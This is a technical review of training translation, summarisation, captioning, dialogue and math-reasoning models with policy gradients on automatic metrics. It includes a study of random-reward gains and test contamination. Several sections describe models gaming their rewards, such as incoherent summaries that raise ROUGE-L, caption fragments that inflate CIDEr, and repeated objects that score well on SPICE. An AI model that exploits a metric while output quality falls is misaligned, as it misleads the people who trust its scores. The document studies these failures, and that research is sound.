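Between 2015 and 2017, several groups used policy gradients to train translation, summarisation and image-captioning models on the metrics their fields used to evaluate such models. Scores on the training metric nearly always rose. Only some of the groups also asked people to rate the outputs, and those ratings didn't always rise when the metric did.

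### How BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr count shared words

BLEU and ROUGE compare an output with a reference text by counting n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive words. BLEU mainly measures precision. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, let $p_n$ be the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. BLEU multiplies the geometric mean of the four shares by a brevity penalty, BP:

$$\mathrm{BLEU}=\mathrm{BP}\cdot(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4},\qquad \mathrm{BP}=\min\big(1,\ e^{\,1-\ell_{\text{ref}}/\ell_{\text{out}}}\big)$$

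where $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ and $\ell_{\text{out}}$ are the lengths of the reference and the output in words. Without the penalty, a two-word fragment copied from the reference would have nearly perfect precision. An n-gram also earns credit only as many times as the reference contains it, so repeating "the" seven times doesn't pay.

ROUGE-N measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the output contains:

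$$\text{ROUGE-N}=\frac{\text{matching n-grams}}{\text{n-grams in the reference}}$$

ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the output and the reference, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $L$ words, the usual score, which balances precision and recall, is $2L/(\ell_{\text{out}}+\ell_{\text{ref}})$, where $\ell_{\text{out}}$ and $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ are the lengths of the output and the reference in words.

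Suppose the reference is "the minister did not sign the new treaty". One system writes "the minister did sign the new treaty", which is false. All seven of its words occur in the reference, as do five of its six two-word sequences, three of its five three-word sequences and one of its four four-word sequences. The geometric mean of these fractions is $(1\times0.833\times0.6\times0.25)^{1/4}\approx0.59$. The output is one word shorter than the reference, so the brevity penalty is $e^{-1/7}\approx0.87$ and BLEU is 0.52. Another system writes "the minister never signed the new treaty", which is correct. It shares no four-word sequence with the reference, so its four-word precision $p_4$ is zero, which makes its BLEU zero.

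| Metric | "did sign" (false) | "never signed" (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.52 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| GLEU | 0.62 | 0.35 |

The false sentence scores higher on every metric in the table. The word "not" reverses the meaning, but it is one word in eight, and the metrics give it no more weight than "the".

The zero for the correct sentence is a different problem. Papers normally report BLEU for a whole test set, adding up the matches in all the sentences before calculating the shares, so one sentence without a four-word match does little damage. A policy gradient needs a score for each sampled sentence. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) therefore introduced GLEU, the last metric in the table. It pools all n-grams of one to four words, calculates their precision and their recall, and keeps the smaller of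 the two, which amounts to

$$\mathrm{GLEU}=\frac{\text{matching n-grams}}{\max(\text{n-grams in output},\ \text{n-grams in reference})}$$

The correct sentence has 22 n-grams and the reference has 26. Nine of them match, and dividing by the larger count gives a score of $9/26\approx0.35$ instead of zero. Padding or shortening a sentence doesn't raise the score by itself. The Google researchers found that GLEU correlates well with BLEU over a whole corpus.

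CIDEr was developed for image captioning, where each picture usually has several reference captions. It weights each n-gram by how rare it is across the dataset's captions, so "giraffe" counts for much more than "on a", and it averages the caption's similarity to each reference. The variant CIDEr-D adds penalties for wrong length and repeated words. CIDEr still does not treat "not" specially, but it rewards a caption for naming the unusual thing in the picture.

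### How far the metrics rose

Ranzato and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to write headlines from the first sentence of a news article, translate German subtitles of TED talks into English, and caption photographs. The reward was ROUGE-2 for headlines and BLEU for the other two tasks. REINFORCE never converged in a reasonable time when training started from random parameters. The method that worked, MIXER, first trains the network to imitate the reference texts, then gradually shifts to REINFORCE. When the shift begins, the network samples only the last two or three words of each text, and REINFORCE trains it to choose them using the finished text's score as the reward. It still learns the earlier words by imitation. After more epochs, the sampled part grows by another two or three words, and this repeats until the network samples the whole text.

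ROUGE-2 scores for headlines rose from 13.0 to 16.2, and BLEU scores rose from 17.7 to 20.7 for translations and from 27.8 to 29.2 for captions (all on a scale of 0 to 100). The reward may not account for all of these gains. Feeding the network some of its own words during ordinary imitation, with no reward, raised the translation score to 20.1, which is most of the gain. The same technique raised the caption score only to 28.2 and lowered the headline score to 12.2. Researchers still dispute other explanations of such gains, which concern what a policy gradient does to a model that has already learned to imitate.

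The main experiment also gave an early sign that the choice of metric matters. The imitation model scored 8.2 on BLEU. Training on BLEU raised this to 9.3 and also raised ROUGE-2, to 15.1, but training on ROUGE-2 lowered BLEU to 5.8. A plausible reason is that ROUGE-2 measures only recall, so extra words don't lower its score, while BLEU penalizes them.

In *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, researchers at IBM used CIDEr-D as the reward and the score of the model's greedy caption as the baseline. They trained on 113,287 photographs with five captions each. CIDEr rose from 90.9 to 106.3, compared with 104.9 when they trained the same model with MIXER. They also found that captioning didn't need MIXER's schedule. After ordinary imitation training, they could switch the whole sentence to reward training at once, which was faster and worked as well or better.

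They then repeated the training with other metrics as the reward, including METEOR, an overlap metric that also credits synonyms and word stems. The table gives the change in each score from the imitation model, in points:

| Reward | Change in CIDEr | Change in BLEU-4 | Change in ROUGE-L | Change in METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr-D | +15.4 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| BLEU | +3.5 | +4.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
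| ROUGE-L | +6.8 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| METEOR | −10.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 | +1.8 |

Training on each metric gave the best score on that metric. Training on CIDEr-D also raised the other three scores, and training on several metrics together did no better overall. Training on METEOR raised it by 1.8 points but lowered every other score, including CIDEr by more than 10 points.

CIDEr-D also had a loophole, despite its penalties for wrong length and repetition. In early runs, most of the gains came from fragments such as "with a" and "and a", because the reference captions contain many such sequences and CIDEr-D didn't require sentences to be complete. Counting the end-of-sentence marker as a word fixed this. A caption that stops after "with a" then ends in an n-gram, "a" followed by the marker, that a normal reference doesn't contain.

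The IBM experiment didn't include human ratings. The researchers thought the models with visual attention described pictures more accurately after the reward training, particularly odd pictures. For a picture with a boat in an unusual place, the imitation model's best caption was "a blue of a building with a blue umbrella on it". After training on CIDEr-D, it was "a blue boat is sitting on the side of a building". But they saw little difference between systems on ordinary test photographs, although CIDEr had risen by well over 10 points.

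### What readers thought of the outputs

Google's translation experiment was much larger than MIXER's. The English–French training set had 36 million sentence pairs, and imitation training took about six days on 96 graphics processors. The researchers then trained the model for about three more days with GLEU as the reward, using the mean score of 15 sampled translations per sentence as the baseline. The average single-model BLEU score rose from 38.95 to 39.92. On English–German, the same procedure did not improve the test score (24.67 before and 24.60 after), although the score on the development data rose by about 0.4.

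Raters fluent in both languages scored 500 English–French translations from 0 to 6. Reward training had raised the BLEU of the system they rated, which combined eight models, by 0.81, but its average rating was 4.46 before the training and 4.44 after. The reference translations scored 4.82, so there was still room for improvement. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* offers three possible reasons for the result: the sample was small, the BLEU gain was small, and BLEU may not match what people value in a translation. The experiment can't separate them. Because of this doubt, the researchers left reward training out of their experiments on Google's production data.

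Their results also suggest that about half of the improvement from the reward training came from translating the whole sentence and stopping at the right place, which decoding rules can achieve with much less computation. Google's decoder, the program that picks the final translation, can correct for length and penalise a translation that skips parts of the source. Adding these two rules raised the imitation model's BLEU on the development data from 30.3 to 31.4. After the reward training, the same rules raised it only from 32.0 to 32.2. So the reward training added 1.7 points without the rules and 0.8 with them.

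In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) provide the clearest case of ROUGE scores conflicting with readers' judgements. They trained a summariser on 287,113 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, using ROUGE-L as the reward and a greedy baseline. They trained one version on the reward alone and another on a mixed objective that kept some of the imitation loss. Five people then rated each summary of 100 test articles for readability and relevance, without knowing which system had produced it.

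| Training | Metric, before → after | Human rating, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Google, GLEU plus imitation | BLEU 40.35 → 41.16 | Quality 4.46 → 4.44 (of 6) |
| Paulus and colleagues, ROUGE-L alone | ROUGE-L 35.5 → 39.1 | Readability 6.76 → 4.18, relevance 7.14 → 6.32 (of 10) |
| Paulus and colleagues, ROUGE-L plus imitation | ROUGE-L 35.5 → 36.9 | Readability 6.76 → 7.04, relevance 7.14 → 7.45 (of 10) |

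The version with the highest ROUGE-L was by far the least readable. Its summaries tended to begin well and become incoherent towards the end. One about the racing driver Jenson Button finished with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." and still scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, against 41.6 for the imitation model's summary of the same article. Scattered words probably raise ROUGE-L because it allows gaps between matching words. A stray "in" or "and" lengthens the matching sequence if the reference contains that word after the previous match, and the formula does not measure whether the words form a sentence.

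The fall of 2.6 points in readability is too large to be due to chance in a sample of 100 articles. The improvement from the mixed objective is much less certain, because it is only about 0.3 points on each scale and Paulus and colleagues report no margin of error. Better readability also doesn't guarantee a better summary. The mixed model wrote whole sentences about the same race, but one of them calls Button "his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which makes no sense.

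Training with ROUGE-2 as the reward produced summaries that almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off mid-sentence. A pure recall reward would produce this result, but the paper doesn't specify whether the reward was recall or a score that also counts precision.

### Why researchers kept some imitation

Google and Paulus and colleagues both mixed the imitation loss into the objective:

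$$\mathcal{L}=\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}+(1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}$$

Paulus and colleagues set $\gamma=0.9984$, which leaves imitation a weight of only 0.0016. Google wrote the sum slightly differently and gave imitation a weight of 0.017 relative to the reward. Such small weights can still have a substantial effect over a long run, partly because the reward term is small too. If a sampled summary scores 0.05 more than the greedy one, the reward term multiplies the gradient for each of its words by about 0.05, roughly 30 times the imitation weight of 0.0016. The reward updates also vary in direction from sample to sample and largely cancel, while the imitation updates keep pushing towards the same references.

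Researchers mix the metric reward with an imitation loss because BLEU and ROUGE don't measure fluency beyond a few words, whereas next-word prediction mostly measures fluency. The imitation loss heavily penalizes endings such as "And. ." because they are very rare in the references. The KL penalty, which later became the standard tool, also discourages such endings, but it keeps the policy close to its starting model instead of to the human texts.

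On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the mixed objective improved ROUGE-L by less than half as much as the reward alone. But Paulus and colleagues also trained on New York Times articles, where the mixed objective did almost as well as the reward alone (ROUGE-L was 43.1 and 43.3, respectively, up from 40.4). They collected no human ratings for that dataset, which might have shown whether training on the reward alone also spoiled the endings of these shorter summaries.

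### Weighting several metrics

If each metric misses different errors, a weighted sum may be harder to exploit than any single metric. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) tested this on photographs from the COCO dataset in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*. They first combined the metrics used on the official COCO leaderboard. Because the metrics have different scales, they chose weights that made the terms roughly equal in size, such as 5 for METEOR, 2 for ROUGE and 1 for CIDEr. A simple model trained on this sum ranked ahead of the five best systems on the leaderboard at the time.

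However, captions written by people scored lower on the leaderboard's metrics than those from the systems that had won the 2015 competition, even though people were still much better at the task. Liu and colleagues therefore turned to SPICE, a metric that parses captions into graphs of objects, attributes and relations and compares the graphs. It correlated well with human ratings and ranked human captions above those of the competing systems.

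SPICE alone turned out to be a bad reward. For a picture of a fire truck, the policy wrote a long caption that included "on a street with a bus on the street with a bus". SPICE scores only the caption's scene graph, so it doesn't penalize repeating an object as long as the sentence parses. Liu and colleagues concluded that a metric used for evaluation needs to give high scores to good captions, but any metric used as a reward must also give low scores to bad ones, including odd captions that no system had produced before. The published correlations between SPICE and human ratings were based on captions written by people and existing systems, so they couldn't show how SPICE would score captions from a policy trained to maximize it.

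Their solution was SPIDEr, the sum of SPICE and CIDEr with equal weights. CIDEr penalises the repetition, and SPICE checks the content. Human raters then judged captions for 492 test photographs as bad, okay, good or excellent. They rated 38% of the imitation model's captions as at least okay. Training on either SPIDEr or the leaderboard sum improved on this by a statistically significant margin. SPIDEr beat the leaderboard sum by 4 percentage points, although it scored lower on every leaderboard metric. The figure for human captions, from a different sample, was 87%. So training on the leaderboard metrics did help, in contrast to Google's result for translation, but a better leaderboard score didn't mean better captions. *Context-Aware Visual Policy Network for Fine-Grained Image Captioning* (2019) found CIDEr and SPIDEr the best rewards overall, but noted that SPIDEr makes training slower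 because SPICE takes so long to compute.

Researchers on summarisation tried similar combinations. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) describes one reward that gives more weight to important words and another for summaries that follow logically from other text. Combining the two, while keeping some imitation loss, beat a ROUGE reward on all four automatic metrics. Human raters also preferred the result on relevance and readability, but they compared it with an earlier model trained without any reward, so their ratings don't show how much the extra rewards added. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization* (2019) warns that ROUGE alone can lead to repetition and poor fluency. It proposes BERTScore, which compares words by their representations in a neural network, so synonyms can earn credit. BERTScore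 is still a fixed reward, because the network learned from ordinary text, not preferences.

### Scores near zero and credit for single words

A common objection to BLEU as a reward is that most sampled sentences score close to zero, which leaves the policy little to learn from. This is likely because BLEU takes a geometric mean of n-gram precisions, so a sentence that shares no four-word sequence with a reference scores exactly zero, however good it is otherwise. Weak models rarely produce such a sequence.

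ROUGE-2 requires matches of only two consecutive words, but it has the same problem with short texts. Ranzato and colleagues print several systems' headlines for an article whose reference is "greece risks bankruptcy without radical action". None of the four headlines shares two consecutive words with the reference, so all four score zero. In one, Greece threatens something, while MIXER's headline says that "greece does not take radical measures", which turns a warning into a statement of fact. If one policy produced four samples like these, they would tie, and the policy would learn nothing from the reward.

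Low scores do little harm if they aren't tied, because a larger step size makes up for the small numbers. The objection is therefore weaker against GLEU or ROUGE-L, which give partial credit to nearly any sensible sentence, and against a sum of metrics, which rarely produces ties. It is also weaker when the starting model is good. In 2025, researchers returned to BLEU rewards with much stronger starting models.

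A related complaint is that the score arrives only when the text is finished, so each word gets the same credit. One answer is to reward each word by how much it changes the score of the text so far:

$$r_t=R(y_{1:t})-R(y_{1:t-1}),\qquad \sum_{t}r_t=R(y)$$

where $y_{1:t}$ is the first $t$ words of the output $y$, and an empty text scores zero. The terms cancel in pairs, so the total stays the same. In the sentence "the minister did sign the new treaty", ROUGE-2 pays 1/7 for each word that completes a two-word sequence from the reference. "Sign" earns nothing, because "did sign" isn't in the reference, and the five words that complete a match earn 1/7 each. The update for a word can then ignore the rewards for the words before it, which it couldn't have influenced, and this reduces the noise. But if a headline has no matches, every step also earns zero. Step-wise rewards of this kind help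 to divide up a score, and they can't create one.

Liu and colleagues used a more expensive method that can help in such cases. After each word $y_t$, the policy finishes the caption $K$ times, and the average score of the results becomes the estimated value of the word:

$$Q(y_{1:t-1},y_t)\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R\big(y_{1:t},\,y^{(k)}_{t+1:T}\big)$$

where $y^{(k)}_{t+1:T}$ is the $k$-th continuation. If the policy has written "a red fire" and adds "truck", some of the continuations will probably score well even if the original caption went wrong afterwards. "Truck" then gets credit for a good choice. With three continuations per word, a ten-word caption needs nearly 30 more captions, each with its own score. Liu and colleagues found that training was still only about twice as slow as imitation, because the continuations run in parallel and need no gradient calculation. For a large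 language model writing long answers, the cost would be far higher.

Training with continuations mostly improved stability. With the leaderboard sum as the reward, their own version of MIXER reached a CIDEr score of 0.924 with its original optimiser, below the imitation model's 0.947. A better optimiser raised this to 0.991, but only in the best of ten runs with different settings. Training with continuations gave 1.013, and repeated runs gave similar results. The IBM researchers tried a variant that needs less compute, in which the model finishes each partial caption greedily and that caption's score is the baseline for the next word. They found no significant gain over a single greedy baseline for the whole caption. For texts as short as captions, a good baseline may remove most of the noise that word-by-word credit could remove.

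### Dialogue rewards without a reference text

Overlap metrics are poorly suited to open conversation because a question like "How old are you?" has many good replies, most of which share few words with the one in the dataset. Training by imitation also favors replies such as "I don't know", which is common in the data and fits almost any question. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) uses a reward that needs no reference reply and scores a reply $a$ on three properties.

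To measure whether the reply is easy to answer, they listed eight dull responses, such as "I have no idea", and calculated how likely an imitation model would be to respond to $a$ with each of them:

$$r_1=-\frac{1}{8}\sum_{s\in S}\frac{1}{|s|}\log p(s\mid a)$$

where $S$ is the list and $|s|$ is the number of tokens in a response. The less likely the dull responses are, the higher the reward. The second term discourages speakers from repeating themselves. It compares the network's internal representation $h_a$ of the reply with the representation $h_b$ of the same speaker's previous turn:

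$$r_2=-\log\cos(h_b,h_a)$$

A cosine of 0.9, for two very similar turns, gives a reward of 0.11, while a cosine of 0.1 gives 2.3. A policy could earn a high score on both terms by changing the subject at random or writing nonsense. The third term guards against this by asking how well the reply fits the conversation:

$$r_3=\frac{1}{|a|}\log p(a\mid c)+\frac{1}{|q|}\log p_{\text{back}}(q\mid a)$$

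where $c$ is the last two turns, $q$ is the turn that $a$ answers, and $p_{\text{back}}$ comes from a model trained to guess the earlier turn from the later one. "I don't know" does badly on the backward part because it could answer almost anything, so it gives little hint of the question. The total reward is $0.25\,r_1+0.25\,r_2+0.5\,r_3$, so coherence counts for as much as the other two together. Neural networks calculate all three terms, but they learned from film subtitles, and nobody fitted them to preferences. This makes it a fixed reward.

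Li and colleagues trained the model by having two copies of it talk to each other, at first for two turns and later for up to five. The policy gradient used the sum of the rewards over the conversation. They started from a model already trained to favour replies specific to the question, since an ordinary imitation model would have produced too many dull replies in these conversations. They also chose opening lines that were unlikely to prompt the reply "I don't know what you are talking about".

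Li and colleagues report that the conversations lasted longer before becoming repetitive and that the replies invited more response. In one example, the earlier model's two speakers end up saying "See you later" to each other endlessly. After training, the same opening, "Where are you going?", leads to a short dramatic exchange about a police station. But that conversation also ends with "I don't know what you are talking about", one of the phrases on the list of dull responses. Conversation length and variety are close to what the model was rewarded for, so the human judgements that Li and colleagues also collected are more independent evidence.

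The weights in such a reward matter as much as the terms. *Learning as Conversation* (2022) describes a system that teaches people about a subject through dialogue, with one reward for covering the source material and another for coherence. When the researchers trained it on coverage alone, it conveyed more information but became so incoherent that it performed worse overall than the model without reward training. Training on coherence alone produced smoother conversations that taught little. With both rewards, the system covered less than with the coverage reward alone, but it was much more coherent and clearly better than the model without reward training.

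## Does the improvement come from the reward?

A policy gradient reinforces only the outputs the policy samples, and a pretrained text generator mostly samples words that already have a high probability. If nearly every sample earns a positive reward, training may just make the likely words likelier. A translation model's BLEU score could then rise after training on BLEU without the model learning anything from the differences between scores.

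### How a constant reward can change a policy

If every output earns a reward of 1, the average gradient is zero, by the same proof that shows a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. The policy can still change, because each training step uses only a few samples, which rarely match the average. For example, suppose a policy picks word A with probability 0.9 and word B otherwise. Sampling A raises A's parameter by 0.1, and sampling B lowers it by 0.9, in units of the step size. These effects cancel on average, since $0.9\times0.1=0.1\times0.9$, but nine steps in ten raise A's parameter. If the run visits this context only three times, it has about a 73% chance of sampling only A.

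Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, called this the peakiness effect. They measured peakiness by the probability of the most likely token, the total probability of the ten most likely tokens, and the entropy $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, which falls as probability concentrates on fewer tokens.

They first simulated the choice of a single word. The policy had one adjustable number for each of 30,715 tokens, with starting values taken from a trained translation model. They took one REINFORCE step from each of 10,000 such starting points, with a constant reward of 1. The average entropy of the token distributions fell from 2.9 to 2.85, and far more steps raised the probability of the top tokens than lowered it.

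In a second simulation, the reward was informative. The correct token earned 2, the other tokens in the initial top ten earned 1, and the rest earned 0. Within 100,000 steps, REINFORCE made the correct token the most likely one only if it had started as the second most likely. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps, which is roughly the length of a real training run by the paper's estimate. The entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001, so the policy almost always sampled the same token.

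Choshen and colleagues then trained a real German–English model with BLEU as the reward. Its test score rose from 30.31 to 30.73, and to 30.72 when they repeated the training with a constant reward of 1. Training with BLEU also made the model peakier, lowering its average entropy from 3.45 to 2.82. More of the reference tokens ranked first and fewer ranked second. The lower ranks hardly changed, even though the starting model had ranked the reference token fourth or lower in about half the cases where it didn't rank it first.

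Sharpening alone can't change a greedy translation, because the most likely token stays the most likely. It can change the result of beam search, which keeps several partial translations and compares their total probabilities. A real model also uses the same parameters in every context, so a training step that sharpens the distribution in one context may change the ranking of tokens in another.

The constant-reward result is striking, but the BLEU reward had produced a gain of only 0.42 points, so there was little improvement to explain. Choshen and colleagues also drew the reward-training sentences from the pretraining data, so the model may have had little left to learn.

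### Translation in a new domain

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested this possibility with two starting models. They had pretrained one on the collection of talks used for the reward training, and the other on WMT15, a collection made up mostly of parliamentary proceedings and web text. They used BLEU as the reward for both and ran each experiment three times. The table gives BLEU on held-out talks with beam search:

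| Training | Same domain | New domain | Rise in the top token's probability, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 | – |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 | 115% |
| BLEU | 34.24 | 22.62 | 89% |
| BLEU, rescaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5 | 34.30 | 23.50 | 88% |
| BLEU minus a running average | 34.40 | 24.53 | 95% |
| Minimum risk training on BLEU | 34.68 | 27.08 | 104% |

In the new domain, the constant reward made the model's output distribution more peaked than any of the BLEU rewards did, but it did not improve the translations. The score fell during training, so the table presumably reports the score from before training. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the constant reward gained 0.09 BLEU on average. Increased peakiness therefore can't explain the gains of 2 to 7 points from the informative rewards.

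In the same domain, Kiegeland and Kreutzer found that all the gains were small, as in the earlier experiment. But the constant reward gained only 0.01, so they didn't reproduce the near-tie between constant and BLEU rewards. The two studies differ in data and training settings, and it is unclear which difference matters.

How the reward entered the update mattered more than the disputed effect. BLEU is never negative, so without a baseline even a bad translation becomes more likely when the policy samples it. Rescaling the scores or subtracting their average lets the update make bad translations less likely, which added 0.9 and 1.9 points in the new domain. Choshen and colleagues had instead found that centring the rewards on zero stopped their model from improving at all, and they took this as further evidence that the reward wasn't responsible for the gain.

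Minimum risk training did best. It samples several translations (five here), rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and raises the average BLEU under the rescaled probabilities. One sample's rescaled probability can rise only if those of others fall. Choshen and colleagues had proved that this method doesn't maximise the expected reward, but in their counterexample the loss is only about 0.002 out of a possible 0.5625 (calculated here from their formulas), so the flaw need not matter much in practice.

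Kiegeland and Kreutzer also trained the WMT15 model directly on the reference translations of the talks, which raised its score to 29.38. BLEU rewards calculated from those references contained information about the new domain, but less than the references themselves.

### Improvement without sampling

If a policy gradient mainly strengthens what a model already does well, a method that never samples might achieve much the same. Pang and He (2020) proposed such a method, GOLD, in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*. GOLD is a policy gradient that uses reference texts instead of samples. It gives more weight to reference tokens to which the model already assigns a high probability, and its reward comes from an imitation model's estimate of how likely a person would be to write them. The model therefore learns mostly from the predictable parts of the references.

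On the task of writing questions about a passage, GOLD raised BLEU from 14.23 to 16.10. Ordinary policy-gradient training with BLEU as the reward, which unlike GOLD samples from the model, raised it only to 14.55. Adding that training after GOLD raised BLEU by a further 0.28. On news summaries, sampling with a ROUGE-2 reward added 0.25 points to the imitation model and 0.33 to the GOLD model.

GOLD also raised the BLEU of greedy outputs on the development data, from 14.1 to 16.1. Sharpening the distribution could not have done this alone, because it leaves the most likely token unchanged at every step. So a model can improve considerably by learning selectively from references, without receiving a score for any text it generates.

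Pang and He concluded that the benefit of sampling was unclear, but their training method may have made it look smaller than it is. They alternated evenly between reward updates and imitation updates, which probably kept the policy closer to the references than in earlier work, where imitation had a tiny weight.

### Random rewards in mathematical reasoning

The dispute returned in 2025, this time over language models trained to solve mathematics problems with rewards for correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's language model for mathematics. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 29.1 percentage points, while assigning rewards at random raised it by 21.4 points.

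Other uninformative rewards also raised accuracy. The gain was 13.8 points when Shao and colleagues rewarded any answer in the expected format, and 24.1 points when they rewarded incorrect answers. The same rewards often failed to improve models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

The peakiness effect of a constant reward can't directly explain the improvement, because GRPO's advantages are all zero when the rewards are equal. Random rewards do produce nonzero advantages, but these should raise each token's probability as often as they lower it. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which upsets this balance.

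Once a token's probability has moved 20% from its old value, clipping blocks only the updates that would move it further. With random rewards, the remaining updates therefore move it back towards its old value. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token that starts at a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which it cannot reach, so clipping can only push it up. A token that starts at 0.01 can reach its upper limit of 0.012, where clipping pushes it back down. Clipping therefore favours whatever the model already does most of the time, provided that training takes several steps per batch.

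In Qwen2.5-Math, one such habit was writing code as part of the reasoning, without running it. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90% under uninformative rewards. If answers with code are more often right, accuracy rises even though the reward carried no information about which answers were right.

Wu and colleagues suspected a simpler cause: the model had already seen the test problems. They gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, and answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems correctly. It completed none of the problems in a set released in May 2025, after the model came out. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 was in the model's training data.

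The next experiment used newly generated arithmetic problems, each with 5 or 10 calculation steps, that no model could have memorised. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily when the reward measured how close its answer was to the correct value. Random rewards gave unstable training and no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. However, the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in that they test long arithmetic, where writing code without running it may help less. This experiment alone therefore can't show whether gains on MATH-500 come from memorised answers or from a useful habit of writing code.

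The measured gain also depends on how the untrained model is prompted. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse when Wu and colleagues put the problems into its official chat format. Much of the apparent gain disappeared when measured against the untrained model's score without that format, because training had mostly taught the model to cope with the prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several such papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official releases and standardised evaluations, and found discrepancies. They argue that a claim of better reasoning should at least require the trained model to beat the untrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt, a baseline that needs no training.

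Memorisation alone doesn't explain why a model that had stored the answers didn't give them before training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards switch the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Wu and colleagues suggest that the memorised answer was already likely but the required format wasn't, so training only had to teach the format.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both the clipping explanation and the view that contamination is the whole story. They report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba family, as well as in Qwen-Math. Their analysis starts from an approximation for how one update without clipping changes the policy's entropy $\mathcal{H}$:

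$$\mathcal{H}(\pi_{\text{new}})-\mathcal{H}(\pi_{\text{old}})\approx-\operatorname{Cov}\big(\log\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x),\,A(x,y)\big)$$

If likely answers tend to have high advantages, the covariance is positive and the entropy falls. Random advantages are unrelated to likelihood, so the formula predicts no change in entropy. In their experiments, the entropy fell anyway, and they attribute the fall to clipping. They also derive a limit on the bias that clipping introduces and conclude that this bias is too small to act as a learning signal.

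Random rewards can sharpen a reasoning model too, but Chen and colleagues found, as Kiegeland and Kreutzer had for translation, that sharpening doesn't guarantee better results. They evaluated mainly on MATH-500, where memorization may still have helped the Qwen models. Memorization is a less convincing explanation for Llama's gains because its completion rate was low. Chen and colleagues also cite a study by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards didn't consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

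The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. It notes that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that the effect of random rewards depends on the prompt as well as the model. When the prompts were random tokens, results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came first. Apparently, a few words can elicit useful behaviour that random updates then happen to reinforce.

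In the original result, correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than random rewards did. Whatever explains the gain from random rewards, a study that attributed all 29.1 points to its reward would have overstated the reward's effect almost fourfold.

### New abilities or more frequent successes

Even an informative reward may only make a model produce more often what it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, investigated this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. To estimate it, they drew $n\ge k$ answers per problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

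$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong. With one right answer among four and $k=2$, the fraction is $3/6$, so pass@2 is 0.5.

Suppose a starting model solves each of two problems in 10% of its attempts. After training, it solves the first in 80% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate has risen from 10% to 40%. But with 64 attempts per problem, the starting model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

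Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better with one attempt, but their starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Given many attempts at the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters solved 23 before training and 19 after, all among the original 23. Lucky guesses explain little of this. The researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems and found at least one valid derivation for most of those solved, both before and after training.

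They also tracked a run of GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved with 1 attempt and with 256:

| GRPO steps | Training problems | New problems of the same kind | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

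The figures support a narrower claim than the paper's general conclusion. After 150 steps, the model had more than doubled its success rate with one attempt, while its pass@256 had hardly changed. On MATH-500, its pass@256 was a point higher than the starting model's. Pass@256 clearly fell only later, when performance was rising much faster on the training problems than on new ones. Overfitting to a small set of problems may explain part of that drop.

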